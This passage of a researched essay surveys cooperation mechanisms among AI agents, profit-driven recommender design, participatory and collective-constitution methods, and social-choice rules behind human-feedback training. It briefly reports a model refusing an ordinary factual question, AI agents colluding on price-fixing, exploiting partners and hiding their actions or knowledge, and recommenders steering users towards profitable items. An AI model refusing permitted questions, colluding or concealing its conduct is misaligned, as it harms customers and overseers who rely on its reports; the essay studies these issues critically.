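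An agent can also use a promise of payment as a threat. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe two drivers heading towards each other. Their total is highest if the first swerves and the second goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2. If they do the reverse, they get 2 and 0, and if they crash, each loses 10. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first would then lose 19 in that outcome, which is worse than crashing. The second therefore has to swerve, and the total drops from 3 to 2.

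### Who gets the gains

Even when a payment leads to the better outcome, one side may take nearly all the benefit. In another of Geffner and colleagues' examples, two firms now get 0 each. A joint project would bring the first firm 10 and cost the second 3, but if only one firm joins, each loses 2. Once the first firm commits to the project, the second loses 2 by staying out and 3 by joining, so the first needs to offer it only 1. The second firm then joins and ends with −2, which is worse than if neither firm could offer payments.

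Geffner and colleagues propose that players make their promises in small, capped steps, and that any player can end the process at any time. If the cap is 1, the first firm adds 1 to its offer in each of six rounds, and the project then pays 4 to the first firm and 3 to the second. If either departs from this plan, both stop and go back to getting 0. With the cap, no single promise is big enough to stop the old outcome from being an equilibrium, so the threat to return to it stays credible. They prove this works for almost any game in which some outcome gives a higher total and leaves everyone better off.

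But the firms could have agreed on other splits, and each firm prefers the one that favours it. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as dividing the gain equally.

Contracts between language models can be lopsided too. In the public goods game of *CoopEval*, players get 1 each if everyone defects and 1.5 each if everyone cooperates. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, so Claude would have done better if everyone had defected. Claude's average varied so much between runs that a few very bad contracts may explain its low score. The group's score of 0.88 doesn't show this gap between players because it is an average over all of them.

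### Payments between agents that learn

The theory so far concerns agents that already know the game. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies agents that are still learning it. It begins with a payment that agent A promises agent B if B sticks to an agreed action. The money can stay in escrow until someone has checked what B did.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, B would gain 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so A must promise B a payment of at least 1 for cooperating. A would lose 2 if B defected, so A is willing to pay up to 2. If each promises the other 1.5, both conditions hold, and the payments cancel out when both cooperate.

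In the learning version, each agent pays the other after every round. The payment is the difference between what the agent received and the least it could have received, whatever its partner did. B's cooperation raises A's payoff by 2, either from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 3, depending on what A does. A therefore pays B 2 for cooperating and nothing for defecting. Cooperating costs B 1 and brings in 2, so B learns to cooperate while pursuing only its own income. The payoffs after these payments are the same as in the contract table above.

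The payments add to B's reward exactly what B's action is worth to A. B therefore learns as if its developer had given A's payoff a weight *w* of 1, although it is still trained to maximize its own profit. It is also better protected against defection than the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards. If B cooperates and A defects, A owes B 2, so B ends with 2 and A with 1.

That protection depends on A actually paying, and the learning procedure assumes that every agent calculates its payments honestly and makes them. An agent that understated its gains would pay less, so the method also needs a way to get truthful reports. Even with escrow, Liu and colleagues show that in some games an agent can profit by withdrawing its promises and breaking the agreement at the same time. They propose a mediator with legal power, which combines the payments and the actions into a single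 binding offer that an agent must accept or refuse as a whole. They prove that, with this mediator, the outcome with the highest total can be an equilibrium in any finite game. But the proof relies on the other agents punishing any agent that refuses the offer, and Liu and colleagues concede that this threat may not be credible.

The guarantee for learning agents also applies only to games in which each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-agent interactions. Halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as many rounds. The agents may also settle on an outcome that is not the best one, but that no single agent can improve in total payoff by changing its own behaviour. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of a shared service, one such outcome is both agents providing quality 0.

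Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, considers a case where only one side pays, such as an insurer offering discounts to a customer whose behaviour affects its costs, while both are still learning. The insurer first tries different offers to find the smallest payment that gets the customer to take each action. It then uses those payments to steer the customer towards the actions that leave the insurer best off after the payment. These actions also have the highest total payoff, because the insurer has to compensate the customer for any loss. If an action is worth 2 to the insurer and costs the customer 1, the insurer pays about 1 and keeps about 1.

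Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible total shrinks towards zero over time. The proof assumes that the customer learns to do nearly as well as it can with whatever offers it receives, which excludes a customer that keeps refusing low offers to get higher ones later. The insurer keeps almost all of the gain because it pays the minimum.

A small simulation accompanies the proof. A learning agent could reach its goal by a fast route that polluted heavily, a slower one that polluted less, or a detour that reduced the pollution. It overwhelmingly took the fast route until the party harmed by the pollution subsidised the detour. The agent then took the detour more often, pollution fell and total welfare rose. Helou used a fixed subsidy, so the simulation supports the general idea of paying a learner but does not test the method of searching for the right payment.

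### Enforcement

A contract works only if someone can see what each agent did and make the agent pay what it owes. In *CoopEval*, the program that ran the games did both. A real marketplace could do the same for deliveries and payments, but it would struggle to check whether an agent had tried hard or given honest advice. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that AI agents can hide both what they do and what they know, and either can make a contract fail.

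Payments also have to make up for the loss, which money can't always do. A mediator removes the need for payments, but the agents and the companies behind them must let a third party decide for them. Repeated interaction requires neither payments nor a mediator, though an agent must be able to see what its partner did and expect to meet it again. A company that can close an account and open another under a new name has little reason to fear retaliation.

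### People outside the agreement

A mechanism secures cooperation among the players it covers, but that cooperation may harm other people. In the example of the two shops, a contract that makes a shop pay its rival more than 1 for cutting its price would keep both prices high, at their customers' expense.

Competition law forbids that contract, so no court would enforce it. But if each shop expects to face the other again with a probability of at least one half, the threat of a price war is enough to keep prices up without a contract. The threat of retaliation in later dealings is therefore the easiest mechanism to set up for a cartel, as it is for honest traders.

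One of the four games in *CoopEval* has the same problem. In the traveller's dilemma, the players are two sellers, and the score reaches 1 when both charge the highest price. An average of 0.71 under contracts counts as a success for cooperation, but customers in a real market would call the sellers' behaviour price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude.

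A contract can also shut out a competitor. Jackson and Wilkie cite a 1987 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which an established seller and its customer sign a contract that keeps a new firm out of the market, even though the result is inefficient. The new firm can't prevent this because it has no chance to make an offer of its own.

In principle, the shops' customers could join the bargaining. Low prices are worth 3 to them and cost the shops 2, so they could pay the shops between 2 and 3 to cut prices, and everyone would gain. But thousands of customers would have to split the payment, and each would prefer to let the others pay. They would also be paying for low prices that they get for free when the shops compete.

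## What does multi-stakeholder design say about profit?

In the example of the two shops, the sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense because nobody counts the customers' losses. In multi-stakeholder design, the designer tries to count such losses by listing the groups that a system affects and building their interests into its objective. Engineers have developed this approach in most detail for recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, products or hotels to show a person. The companies that run these systems have an interest in showing people whatever earns the most.

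### Consumers, providers and the platform

*Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) divides the stakeholders of a recommender system into three groups. Consumers receive the recommendations, providers supply the items, and the platform runs the system. On a hotel-booking site, the guest wants a suitable room at a low price, and the hotel wants as many likely guests as possible to see it. The platform earns a commission on each booking, so it might recommend slightly more expensive hotels (Jannach, 2022, *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*). But it also has to show every hotel to enough people, or some hotels will leave the site.

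One way to combine these interests is a weighted sum. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, describe a version for hotel recommendations at the travel company Expedia:

score = log(u) + α log(p) + β log(m/p)

Here u is the estimated probability that the guest wants the hotel, p is the price, and m is the platform's commission, so m/p is the commission as a share of the price. The weights α and β set how much the price and the commission share matter.

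Suppose a guest has a 10 per cent chance of booking a $100 hotel that pays 10 per cent commission, and an 8 per cent chance of booking a $150 hotel that pays 15 per cent. If both weights are 0, the cheaper hotel ranks first because the guest is more likely to book it. If both are 1, the score is the logarithm of u × m, the platform's expected commission. The more expensive hotel then ranks first, because its expected commission is $1.80, compared with $1.00 for the cheaper one. If the two weights are equal, the more expensive hotel moves ahead once they exceed about 0.28.

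A higher price raises a hotel's score in this formula. The guest's wish to pay less counts only if it makes her less likely to book.

A platform can also maximise profit subject to a floor on relevance. It first excludes items that the customer probably doesn't want, then recommends the most profitable of the rest. Or it can re-rank, which means starting with a list in order of relevance and moving profitable items up. To stop the new list from straying too far from the old one, the Expedia method compares them with a measure called Kendall's tau:

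K = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / (all pairs)

If the order A, B, C becomes B, A, C, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so K is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Training adds a penalty of γ(1 − K), and a larger γ keeps the list closer to the order the guest would want. On real Expedia data, this method gave a better trade-off between bookings and margins than a system with separate business rules.

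### How much profit can a platform take?

Abdollahpouri and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two simulations based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They assigned each film a random profit between $0 and $4, averaging $2. The system predicted how each user would rate each film, from 1 to 5, then moved the most profitable films whose predicted rating was above a set minimum into the user's top ten.

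The first simulation assumed that every user would buy one of the ten films. Without re-ranking, the platform earned slightly more than $2 per user. With a floor of 4.5, it earned over $3, and the recommendations were almost as accurate as before.

But people who see a poor list may buy nothing. In the second simulation, the probability of buying a film depended on its predicted rating, r:

probability = 0.1 × e^(−1.5 × (5 − r))

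This gives a 10 per cent chance of purchase for a film rated 5, 4.7 per cent for one rated 4.5 and 2.2 per cent for one rated 4. A film with a rating of 5 and a profit of $1 earns the platform an average of 10 cents each time it appears. A film with a rating of 4.5 and a profit of $3 earns 14 cents, but one with a rating of 4 earns only 9 cents even at the maximum profit of $4. The platform can therefore gain by recommending slightly worse films, but not much worse ones. Its average profit was about $1.30 per user without re-ranking and was highest with a rating floor of about 4.5. A lower floor let in films that few people would buy, and a higher one left too few profitable films to promote.

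The best floor for the platform depends on how quickly people stop buying as the films get worse. If the 1.5 in the formula were 0.3, the three films would earn 10, 26 and 30 cents, and the platform would do best by recommending the worst one. Customers who can't tell that the recommendations have got worse, or who have nowhere else to go, would therefore get the least protection. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained to return favours had a similar flaw, because they took advantage of partners that never retaliated.

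Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite some evidence from real people, in a study of paid online participants and a field test that sent customers recommendations in email newsletters. In both, taking profit into account increased average revenue without a significant loss of satisfaction. A platform may therefore be able to earn more without customers minding. But satisfaction is an incomplete measure of their welfare, since a customer who is happy with a hotel may never learn that the platform left out a cheaper one.

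Both tests date from 2019 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about chatbots that carry advertising. A chatbot may recommend a single product in the middle of a conversation, with no list of alternatives for the user to compare. It may also have much more information about what would persuade her.

A company that thinks ahead has a selfish reason for restraint. Jannach gives the example of news sites, where sensational headlines attract clicks but may lead disappointed readers to distrust later recommendations. On dating sites, however, even long-term profit conflicts with customers' interests. Customers would be best served by finding a partner at once and never coming back, but the site makes money when they return.

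### The owner has the final say

Burke writes that the system's owner is "the one whose utility should be maximized". Other groups matter because the platform needs them. Job seekers who get useless recommendations may switch to another site, and so may employers who get unsuitable candidates. Burke also allows for owners who value obeying discrimination law or pursuing a social mission, so a charity could use the same methods and give money little weight. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe platforms that steer demand towards their own profit while keeping "an acceptable level of consumer utility".

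Multi-stakeholder design does not by itself put anything before profit. A platform that counts customer satisfaction only because satisfied customers spend more still has a profit objective, no matter how many groups its formula includes.

The same tools can support a more cooperative objective if the owner wants one. Burke proposes that providers use an artificial currency to bid for places in the recommendations. Half of the currency would go to providers from a disadvantaged group, however few they are. With 900 units to share, 10 disadvantaged providers would get 45 each and 90 other providers would get 5 each. This would give the smaller group a real chance of being seen, though the platform would still decide who belongs to it.

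*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) widens the list of stakeholders to include people upstream of the providers, such as songwriters, who earn royalties when a streaming service recommends someone else's recording of their song. It also includes people downstream of the consumers, such as children who read the books that a system recommends to their teacher, and third parties, such as government agencies that enforce discrimination law. The supplier whom the two shops paid less to fund their price cuts would count as upstream.

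They also distinguish measuring the effects on a group from optimising for that group. A streaming service could track what its recommendations do to songwriters' incomes without adding those incomes to its training objective. This would show who loses income when the system pursues profit, though it would not reduce the weight on profit. Burke and colleagues want such measures to start from what each group values. They cite research in which industry practitioners had little freedom to consult stakeholders widely, even when they thought it worthwhile.

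Platforms seldom discuss these trade-offs in public, but Burke and colleagues cite Spotify as an exception. The company says it prioritises listener satisfaction but that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, "may influence our recommendations". The statement leaves out how often this happens and what listeners lose as a result.

Another approach is to let users, rather than the platform, choose the algorithm. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which users could leave a general recommender for one that specialised in a genre. Users with unusual tastes and the creators who served them did better, and others lost little. Being able to leave also protected customers in the film example. But a user who switches may have to leave her viewing history behind, and the new algorithm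 then has little data about her. When Buhayh and colleagues tested different rules for moving this data, the effects on users varied by algorithm.

### Letting stakeholders choose the weights

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried participatory design with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff choose an organisation to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. About 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations, because staff often chose whatever was convenient. Sending food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers would have to drive further.

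For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers interviewed stakeholders about fair allocation and picked the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. These included the driving distance, the poverty rate among the people an organisation served, and the time since its last donation.
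2. Each participant chose repeatedly between two possible recipients. A program learned from these choices how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.
3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.
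4. The charity's staff received the combined list with an explanation, and made the final decision.

When tested on records of past donations, the resulting algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making the drives less efficient. The participants had real influence, because they set the trade-off between a recipient's need and a volunteer's time. But the people who would eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity did not have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. 412 Food Rescue is a charity, so the participants never had to ask an owner to give up profit.

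### A public constitution for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* used public participation to train a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

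The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with rules that this kind of training could not carry out, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. From the remaining 275 statements, they chose those with the broadest support across the two opinion groups they had found among the voters, stopping at 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Finally, they turned each statement into an instruction for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

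Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

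Public input changed the model in ways that fit what people had asked for, though Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed each principle. They also did not specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles. This matters a great deal for a commercial chatbot, because participants could ask for honest answers but did not decide how much revenue Anthropic should give up to provide them.

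*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a form of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. Requiring support from both opinion groups partly answers this objection, because the larger group could not impose a rule that the smaller one rejected. A minority too small to form its own group would still have little protection.

### Simulated participation

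*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) offers a more general method. One example uses real records from an online lender. The system can grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the borrower may repay all of it, part of it or nothing. Three stakeholders (the bank, the applicant and a regulator) each score every combination of decision and result from 0 to 1.

For a new applicant, the system predicts how likely each result is and works out the average score that each stakeholder would give to each decision. For example, if the bank scores full repayment as 1 and no repayment as 0, and the applicant has a 70 per cent chance of the first and a 30 per cent chance of the second, the bank's average score for granting the loan is 0.7. Various formulas can then use these scores to select a compromise among the three stakeholders. The person running the system chooses which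 measures of success matter, such as profit, accuracy or equal treatment of different groups, and weights each one. The system tests all the formulas on past data and adopts the one with the best weighted result.

In the lending example, strategies aimed only at accurate prediction did well on accuracy but worse than the compromises on equal treatment. Giving the stakeholders more selfish scores sharpened this trade-off, and better predictions did not remove it.

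However, no real bank, applicant or regulator took part. Vineis and colleagues wrote the scores themselves, using simple assumptions about what each party would want, and added random variation. Their experiment shows how a system could use people's preferences, but it doesn't measure those preferences. The method also assumes that people report their preferences honestly, although loan applicants have an incentive to exaggerate.

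Even with real participants, the bank could keep control by choosing the final weights. If it put all the weight on profit, the system would adopt whichever strategy earned the most, and the applicants' scores would affect the decision only if counting them raised profit.

### Does participation change anything?

Critics of participatory AI argue that being consulted is worth little without power over the objective. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several versions of this criticism. Sloane and colleagues call it "participation washing" when a company takes people's time and ideas but gives them no influence. Delgado and colleagues found that most projects bring people in after developers have made the main design decisions. Corbett and colleagues found that most projects inform or consult participants, and few share control with them.

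*The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people can tire of repeated consultation when they see no results, though it cites evidence that people trust a system more when they understand how it uses their data.

Some people who affect AI systems or are affected by them have no direct relationship with the developer. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. It describes participation as a ladder: people first need to know what is happening, then to be able to refuse, and finally to be able to shape the result. Many never reach the first rung because a company can use what they post online without their knowledge.

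Ajmani and colleagues also mention people who acted without being invited to take part. Hollywood writers went on strike partly because AI threatened their jobs, and Reddit's volunteer moderators closed about 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. Both groups were able to impose a cost on the companies, an ability that consultation does not provide.

Supporters of participation accept much of this. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community process can overcome the barriers of money and scale in training the largest models. They focus instead on systems that companies and communities build on top of those models. For instance, a retailer's staff and customers could help write the instructions for its sales agent or choose examples for further training. The original developer's choices would remain, but much of the pressure for profit enters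 at this later stage.

Another reply is that participation can grow. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a project that built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training. Vineis and colleagues think the cost of consulting people properly limits the use of participatory AI, which in turn slows the development of better methods. Reusable tools could help with both problems. But neither argument resolves the objection about power, because an owner can ignore participants no matter how many there are.

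Participation can also help people build their own power. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe how marginalised communities can use it to organise and challenge unequal treatment. One of their examples is Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, rate their employers. The tool helped workers avoid bad employers without Amazon having to change its objective.

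A more technical proposal is to build a system from parts that different groups contribute. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) argues that contributors would have a legitimate claim to a say in how others use the system, and that their models could vote on its decisions. So far this is only a possibility, because the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves. Contributors' claim would be stronger if they could withdraw their parts, or if the law or the company's own structure gave them a vote.

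The critics are right on their main point, that nothing in these methods obliges a company to accept a result that lowers its profit. At 412 Food Rescue, participants changed the objective because the charity wanted them to.

### The weights an AI manager uses

A company that wants to put workers or customers ahead of profit still has to get those priorities into its AI system. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tested how well instructions and training do this. They put Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in charge of a simulated firm. In each of 1,000 scenarios, it chose among two to five options for the firm's wages, output or pollution control. The prompt specified how much each option would help or harm shareholders, employees, customers and society.

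The researchers then looked for the weights on the four groups that best explained the model's choices. They used a formula in which options with a higher weighted score are more likely to be chosen. The weights add up to 1, and another number in the formula sets how easily a gain for one group can make up for another's loss.

They first estimated the weights without telling the model anything about the firm, then with a prompt that described the firm as profit-maximising, as balancing everyone's welfare, or as a non-profit. Finally, they trained a separate copy of the model for each type of firm. Using 10,000 generated scenarios, they trained it to prefer an answer that defended the best option under the firm's target weights over one that defended another option. They tested the trained models on 1,000 new scenarios.

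| | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No information about the firm** | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| **Profit: prompt** | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Profit: training** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *Profit: target* | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Balanced: prompt** | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| **Balanced: training** | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
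| *Balanced: target* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Non-profit: prompt** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| **Non-profit: training** | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| *Non-profit: target* | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Prompts raised the priority of profit much more than they lowered it. The profit prompt increased the weight on shareholders by 0.23 and almost eliminated the weights on customers and society. The non-profit prompt lowered the weight on shareholders by only 0.04. The prompt about balancing everyone's welfare slightly raised the weight on employees and changed almost nothing else. Similarly, the "stakeholder aligned" wording in So's experiment gave workers no detectable protection.

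In a typical pollution-control scenario, each unit of reduction costs shareholders 0.75 and benefits society by 5, with no effect on employees or customers. If the formula is treated as a simple weighted sum, the manager favours reducing pollution when 5 times the weight on society is more than 0.75 times the weight on shareholders. When the manager has no information about the firm, these values are 0.76 and 0.25, so it reduces pollution. With the profit prompt, they are 0.06 and 0.43, so it doesn't, even though the benefit to society is more than six times the cost to shareholders.

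Training reduced the weight on shareholders far more than prompts did, but the non-profit's weight fell only to 0.14, when the target was zero. The model trained only for profit also missed its target, and still gave employees more than a quarter of the weight. Foster and Rawski describe the errors as generally modest. That is fair for the balanced firm, where no error was larger than about 0.07, but not for the profit-only firm. A company that trains a model on a set of weights should therefore measure the weights that result.

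The exact figures are uncertain. The formula raises each group's gain or loss to a power, which usually doesn't give a real number when the figure is negative, and society's figure is always negative here unless the firm removes all its pollution. The estimates therefore depend on how the researchers handled those cases. They also come from one small model that is now two years old. Every prompt included the effects of the model's decisions on people, so the model did not have to work them out. A manager in a real firm would have to estimate how much a wage cut hurts employees before any weight on their welfare could affect the decision.

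## How should the interests of different stakeholders be combined?

Participatory methods can show a company what its customers and workers want, but "serve everyone" is too vague to be a training objective.

### Three policies and three answers

Suppose an agent running an online shop can follow one of three policies. The table shows each policy's value to the company, its customers and its workers, followed by three welfare functions.

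| | Company | Customers | Workers | Sum | Lowest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 36 |
| **Policy B** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 80 |
| **Policy C** | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 96 |

Policy A has the highest total payoff, B has the highest minimum payoff and C has the highest product of payoffs. Every group gets something under every policy, so the company could say that any of these policies serves everyone.

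The rules differ on which trade-offs are worthwhile. Moving from C to A raises the company's payoff by 4 and lowers the customers' and workers' payoffs by a combined 3, so the sum rises. But the product falls, because the workers' payoff drops by two-thirds while the company's rises by only half. The lowest payoff also falls, and the company's gain has no effect on it because the company is not the worst-off group.

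Suppose the developer measures the company's payoffs in units twice as large, so that 12, 5 and 8 become 6, 2.5 and 4. Nobody is better or worse off, but C now has the highest sum. If the developer instead adds 10 to each of the company's original payoffs, to include profit from another part of the business, a different option has the highest product.

| | Original figures | Company's figures halved | 10 added to the company's figures |
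|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | A | C | A |
| **Lowest payoff** | B | C | B |
| **Product** | C | C | B |

John Nash's 1950 version of the product avoids the second problem by counting only what each party gains compared with having no agreement. The developer then has to decide what would happen without an agreement. The workers, for example, could have jobs elsewhere or no jobs.

The first problem is harder because the company's payoff may be in dollars and the workers' in injuries avoided. Converting both to dollars doesn't make them comparable, since a dollar usually means more to a low-paid worker than to a large company. Anyone using the sum has to judge how a gain for one group compares with a gain for another, and anyone using the lowest payoff has to judge which group is worst off. The product requires neither judgement, but it can't reflect the view that the workers' gains matter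 more.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules with a fourth, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which measures each party's gain as a share of the most that party could have got. In one version for three parties, the best policy is the one whose smallest share is largest. That is C, whose smallest share is the company's two-thirds. This rule doesn't depend on units, but it can depend on options that nobody would choose. If we add a policy worth 12 to the workers and nothing to anyone else, the workers' share under C falls from three-quarters to one-quarter, and B becomes the best policy.

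Each of the four rules has a defect like this. Under the sum, for example, improving one option can leave some people worse off. If A were worth only 10 to the company, C would have the highest sum. If A's value to the company then rose to 12, the agent would switch to A, and customers and workers would both lose.

A developer can also combine two rules by maximising the sum while guaranteeing each group a minimum. With a floor of 3, A is ruled out and C has a higher sum than B. With a floor of 4, only B is left. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that, in their model, such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. They tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Maximising the sum alone left some people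 worse off than choosing answers at random would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, mostly because satisfying a few people reduced everyone else's welfare.

If nobody chooses a rule, the outcome depends on the model's own habits. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested language models that had to allocate scarce resources over a long period. It reports that many of them favoured efficiency over fairness, and that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it allocated. Simple threats or temptations in the prompt made the allocations fairer but less efficient. A company that tells an agent to "be fair to everyone" is therefore relying on a rule it has not seen and that a few words can change.

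### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for adding up people's interests. He assumed that each person makes consistent choices between risky prospects, as if maximising the average value of some utility. He also assumed that society's choices should be consistent in the same way, and that society should be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. These assumptions imply that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

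Harsanyi's theorem can't settle the choice between policies A, B and C, because it doesn't supply the weights. With equal weights, A is the best of the three. If the workers' payoffs count four times as much as the others', B is best, with 25 to C's 24 and A's 19. Halving the numbers used for the company's payoffs has no effect on the ranking if the developer also doubles the company's weight.

Some economists reject the assumption about society. Suppose a company must give a bonus to one of two equally deserving workers, and it is worth 4 to either. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the bonus to the first worker, but the two options score the same under a weighted sum with equal weights. The product is higher for the coin toss, which gives each worker 2 on average (2 × 2 = 4), than for handing the bonus to the first worker (4 × 0 = 0). A developer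 who finds the coin toss fairer therefore has a reason not to use a sum.

### Arrow's theorem

A developer might try to avoid comparing people's gains by asking each group only to rank the options. Suppose there are three new policies, and the company ranks them X, Y, Z from best to worst, the customers rank them Y, Z, X, and the workers rank them Z, X, Y. Two groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. So whichever policy the agent follows, two groups would prefer the same alternative.

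Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
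- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem does not rule out a fair compromise in any particular case, and often the rankings do not form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes one common case, in which the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. For instance, if the groups are voting on what share of revenue to spend on wages, the middle group's favourite beats every other share in a majority vote, as long as the number of voters is odd.

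Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). According to *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004), the most promising way around the theorem is to use richer information about well-being that can be compared between people. But a developer who takes this route must again decide how much the company's 12 is worth in the workers' units.

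### Human feedback as an election

Companies already combine people's preferences when they train chatbots on human feedback, though few describe it that way. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. The standard formula is

probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around one correct score. When people want different things, fitting the scores in effect combines their preferences by a vote. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the voting rule resembles the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer picked at random from the pool.

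Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether to buy an extended warranty. A blunt answer advises against it, a balanced one gives the pros and cons, and a sales pitch recommends it. Seven out of ten raters rank the answers in that order, from best to worst. The other three like the balanced answer most and the blunt one least.

| | Against blunt | Against balanced | Against pitch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
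| **Blunt** | – | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **Balanced** | 30% | – | 100% | 65% |
| **Pitch** | 30% | 0% | – | 15% |

The blunt answer wins at first. If we add a second sales pitch that rewords the first, everyone prefers the balanced answer to that one too, so the balanced answer's average win rate rises to 77 per cent while the blunt answer's stays at 70. The reward model now gives the balanced answer the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and seven out of ten people still prefer the blunt one.

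This matters in practice because language models generate many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers still have to specify when two answers count as close. Some developers instead record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair. This step can decide the outcome, even though it looks like data cleaning, because it changes the voting rule to one that ranks answers by how many of these contests they win. Under that rule, the blunt answer comes first with or without the extra pitch.

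The match with the Borda count is exact only if the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair and the reward model can score each answer separately. Real reward models learn from a small sample of comparisons and use one formula for all answers, so they can misrank a pair of answers even when everyone prefers the same one. Changing the formula to correct that pair can make it worse on many others, so training may leave the error in place.

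Comparisons also don't show how much people care. The seven raters might only slightly prefer the blunt answer, while the other three might badly need to know about an exception it leaves out. The vote would still be seven to three. Halpern and colleagues report that the resulting loss of welfare can be large. Suppose each person values answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When η is large, any method that takes one comparison from each person can produce total welfare about η/2 times lower than the best possible in the worst case. Reliable raters make the problem worse because they choose the same answer whether their preference is slight or strong.

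Standard training can do worse than that limit, but a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, comes close to it. It trains a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other model. The model can vary its answers, so it doesn't have to pick one winner when majority preferences form a cycle.

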